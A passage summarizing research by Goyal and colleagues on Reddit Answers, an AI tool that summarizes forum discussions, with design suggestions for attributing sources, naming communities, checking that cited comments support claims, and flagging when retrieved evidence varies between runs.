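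Goyal and colleagues recommend visibly attributing first-person reports and separating individual experiences from patterns that recur across sources. They also suggest showing whether a recommendation reflects broad agreement or only a few voices. Where commenters disagree, the answer could quote both sides. Counts should be worded as "nine accounts in one thread" rather than "nine owners," because the accounts may not belong to nine separate people who bought the machine.

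Naming the forum would also give readers a chance to notice advice that may not apply to them. A typical Reddit Answers response drew on about seven communities, and for questions from smaller communities, roughly two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. An answer to a question from r/auslegal, a forum about Australian law, could therefore rest partly on advice from people who live under different laws.

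A link to a forum comment is useful only if the comment supports the claim. Goyal and colleagues used two automated methods to check claims in Reddit Answers against the comments it credited. Both methods flagged claims that couldn't be traced to those comments, but their results differed too much to give a reliable rate of such claims.

A system could also check how much an answer depends on which threads it retrieved. When Goyal and colleagues repeated questions from large communities, only 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts. For small communities, only 24.6% did. They suggest telling users when the evidence changes substantially between runs. If a dehumidifier appears in the answer in one run out of three, it may be there because of a single thread.

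Goyal and colleagues didn't test these designs on readers. They cite earlier research showing that displays of uncertainty don't always convey what their designers intend, so a label such as "one commenter" might make some readers more cautious but not others.
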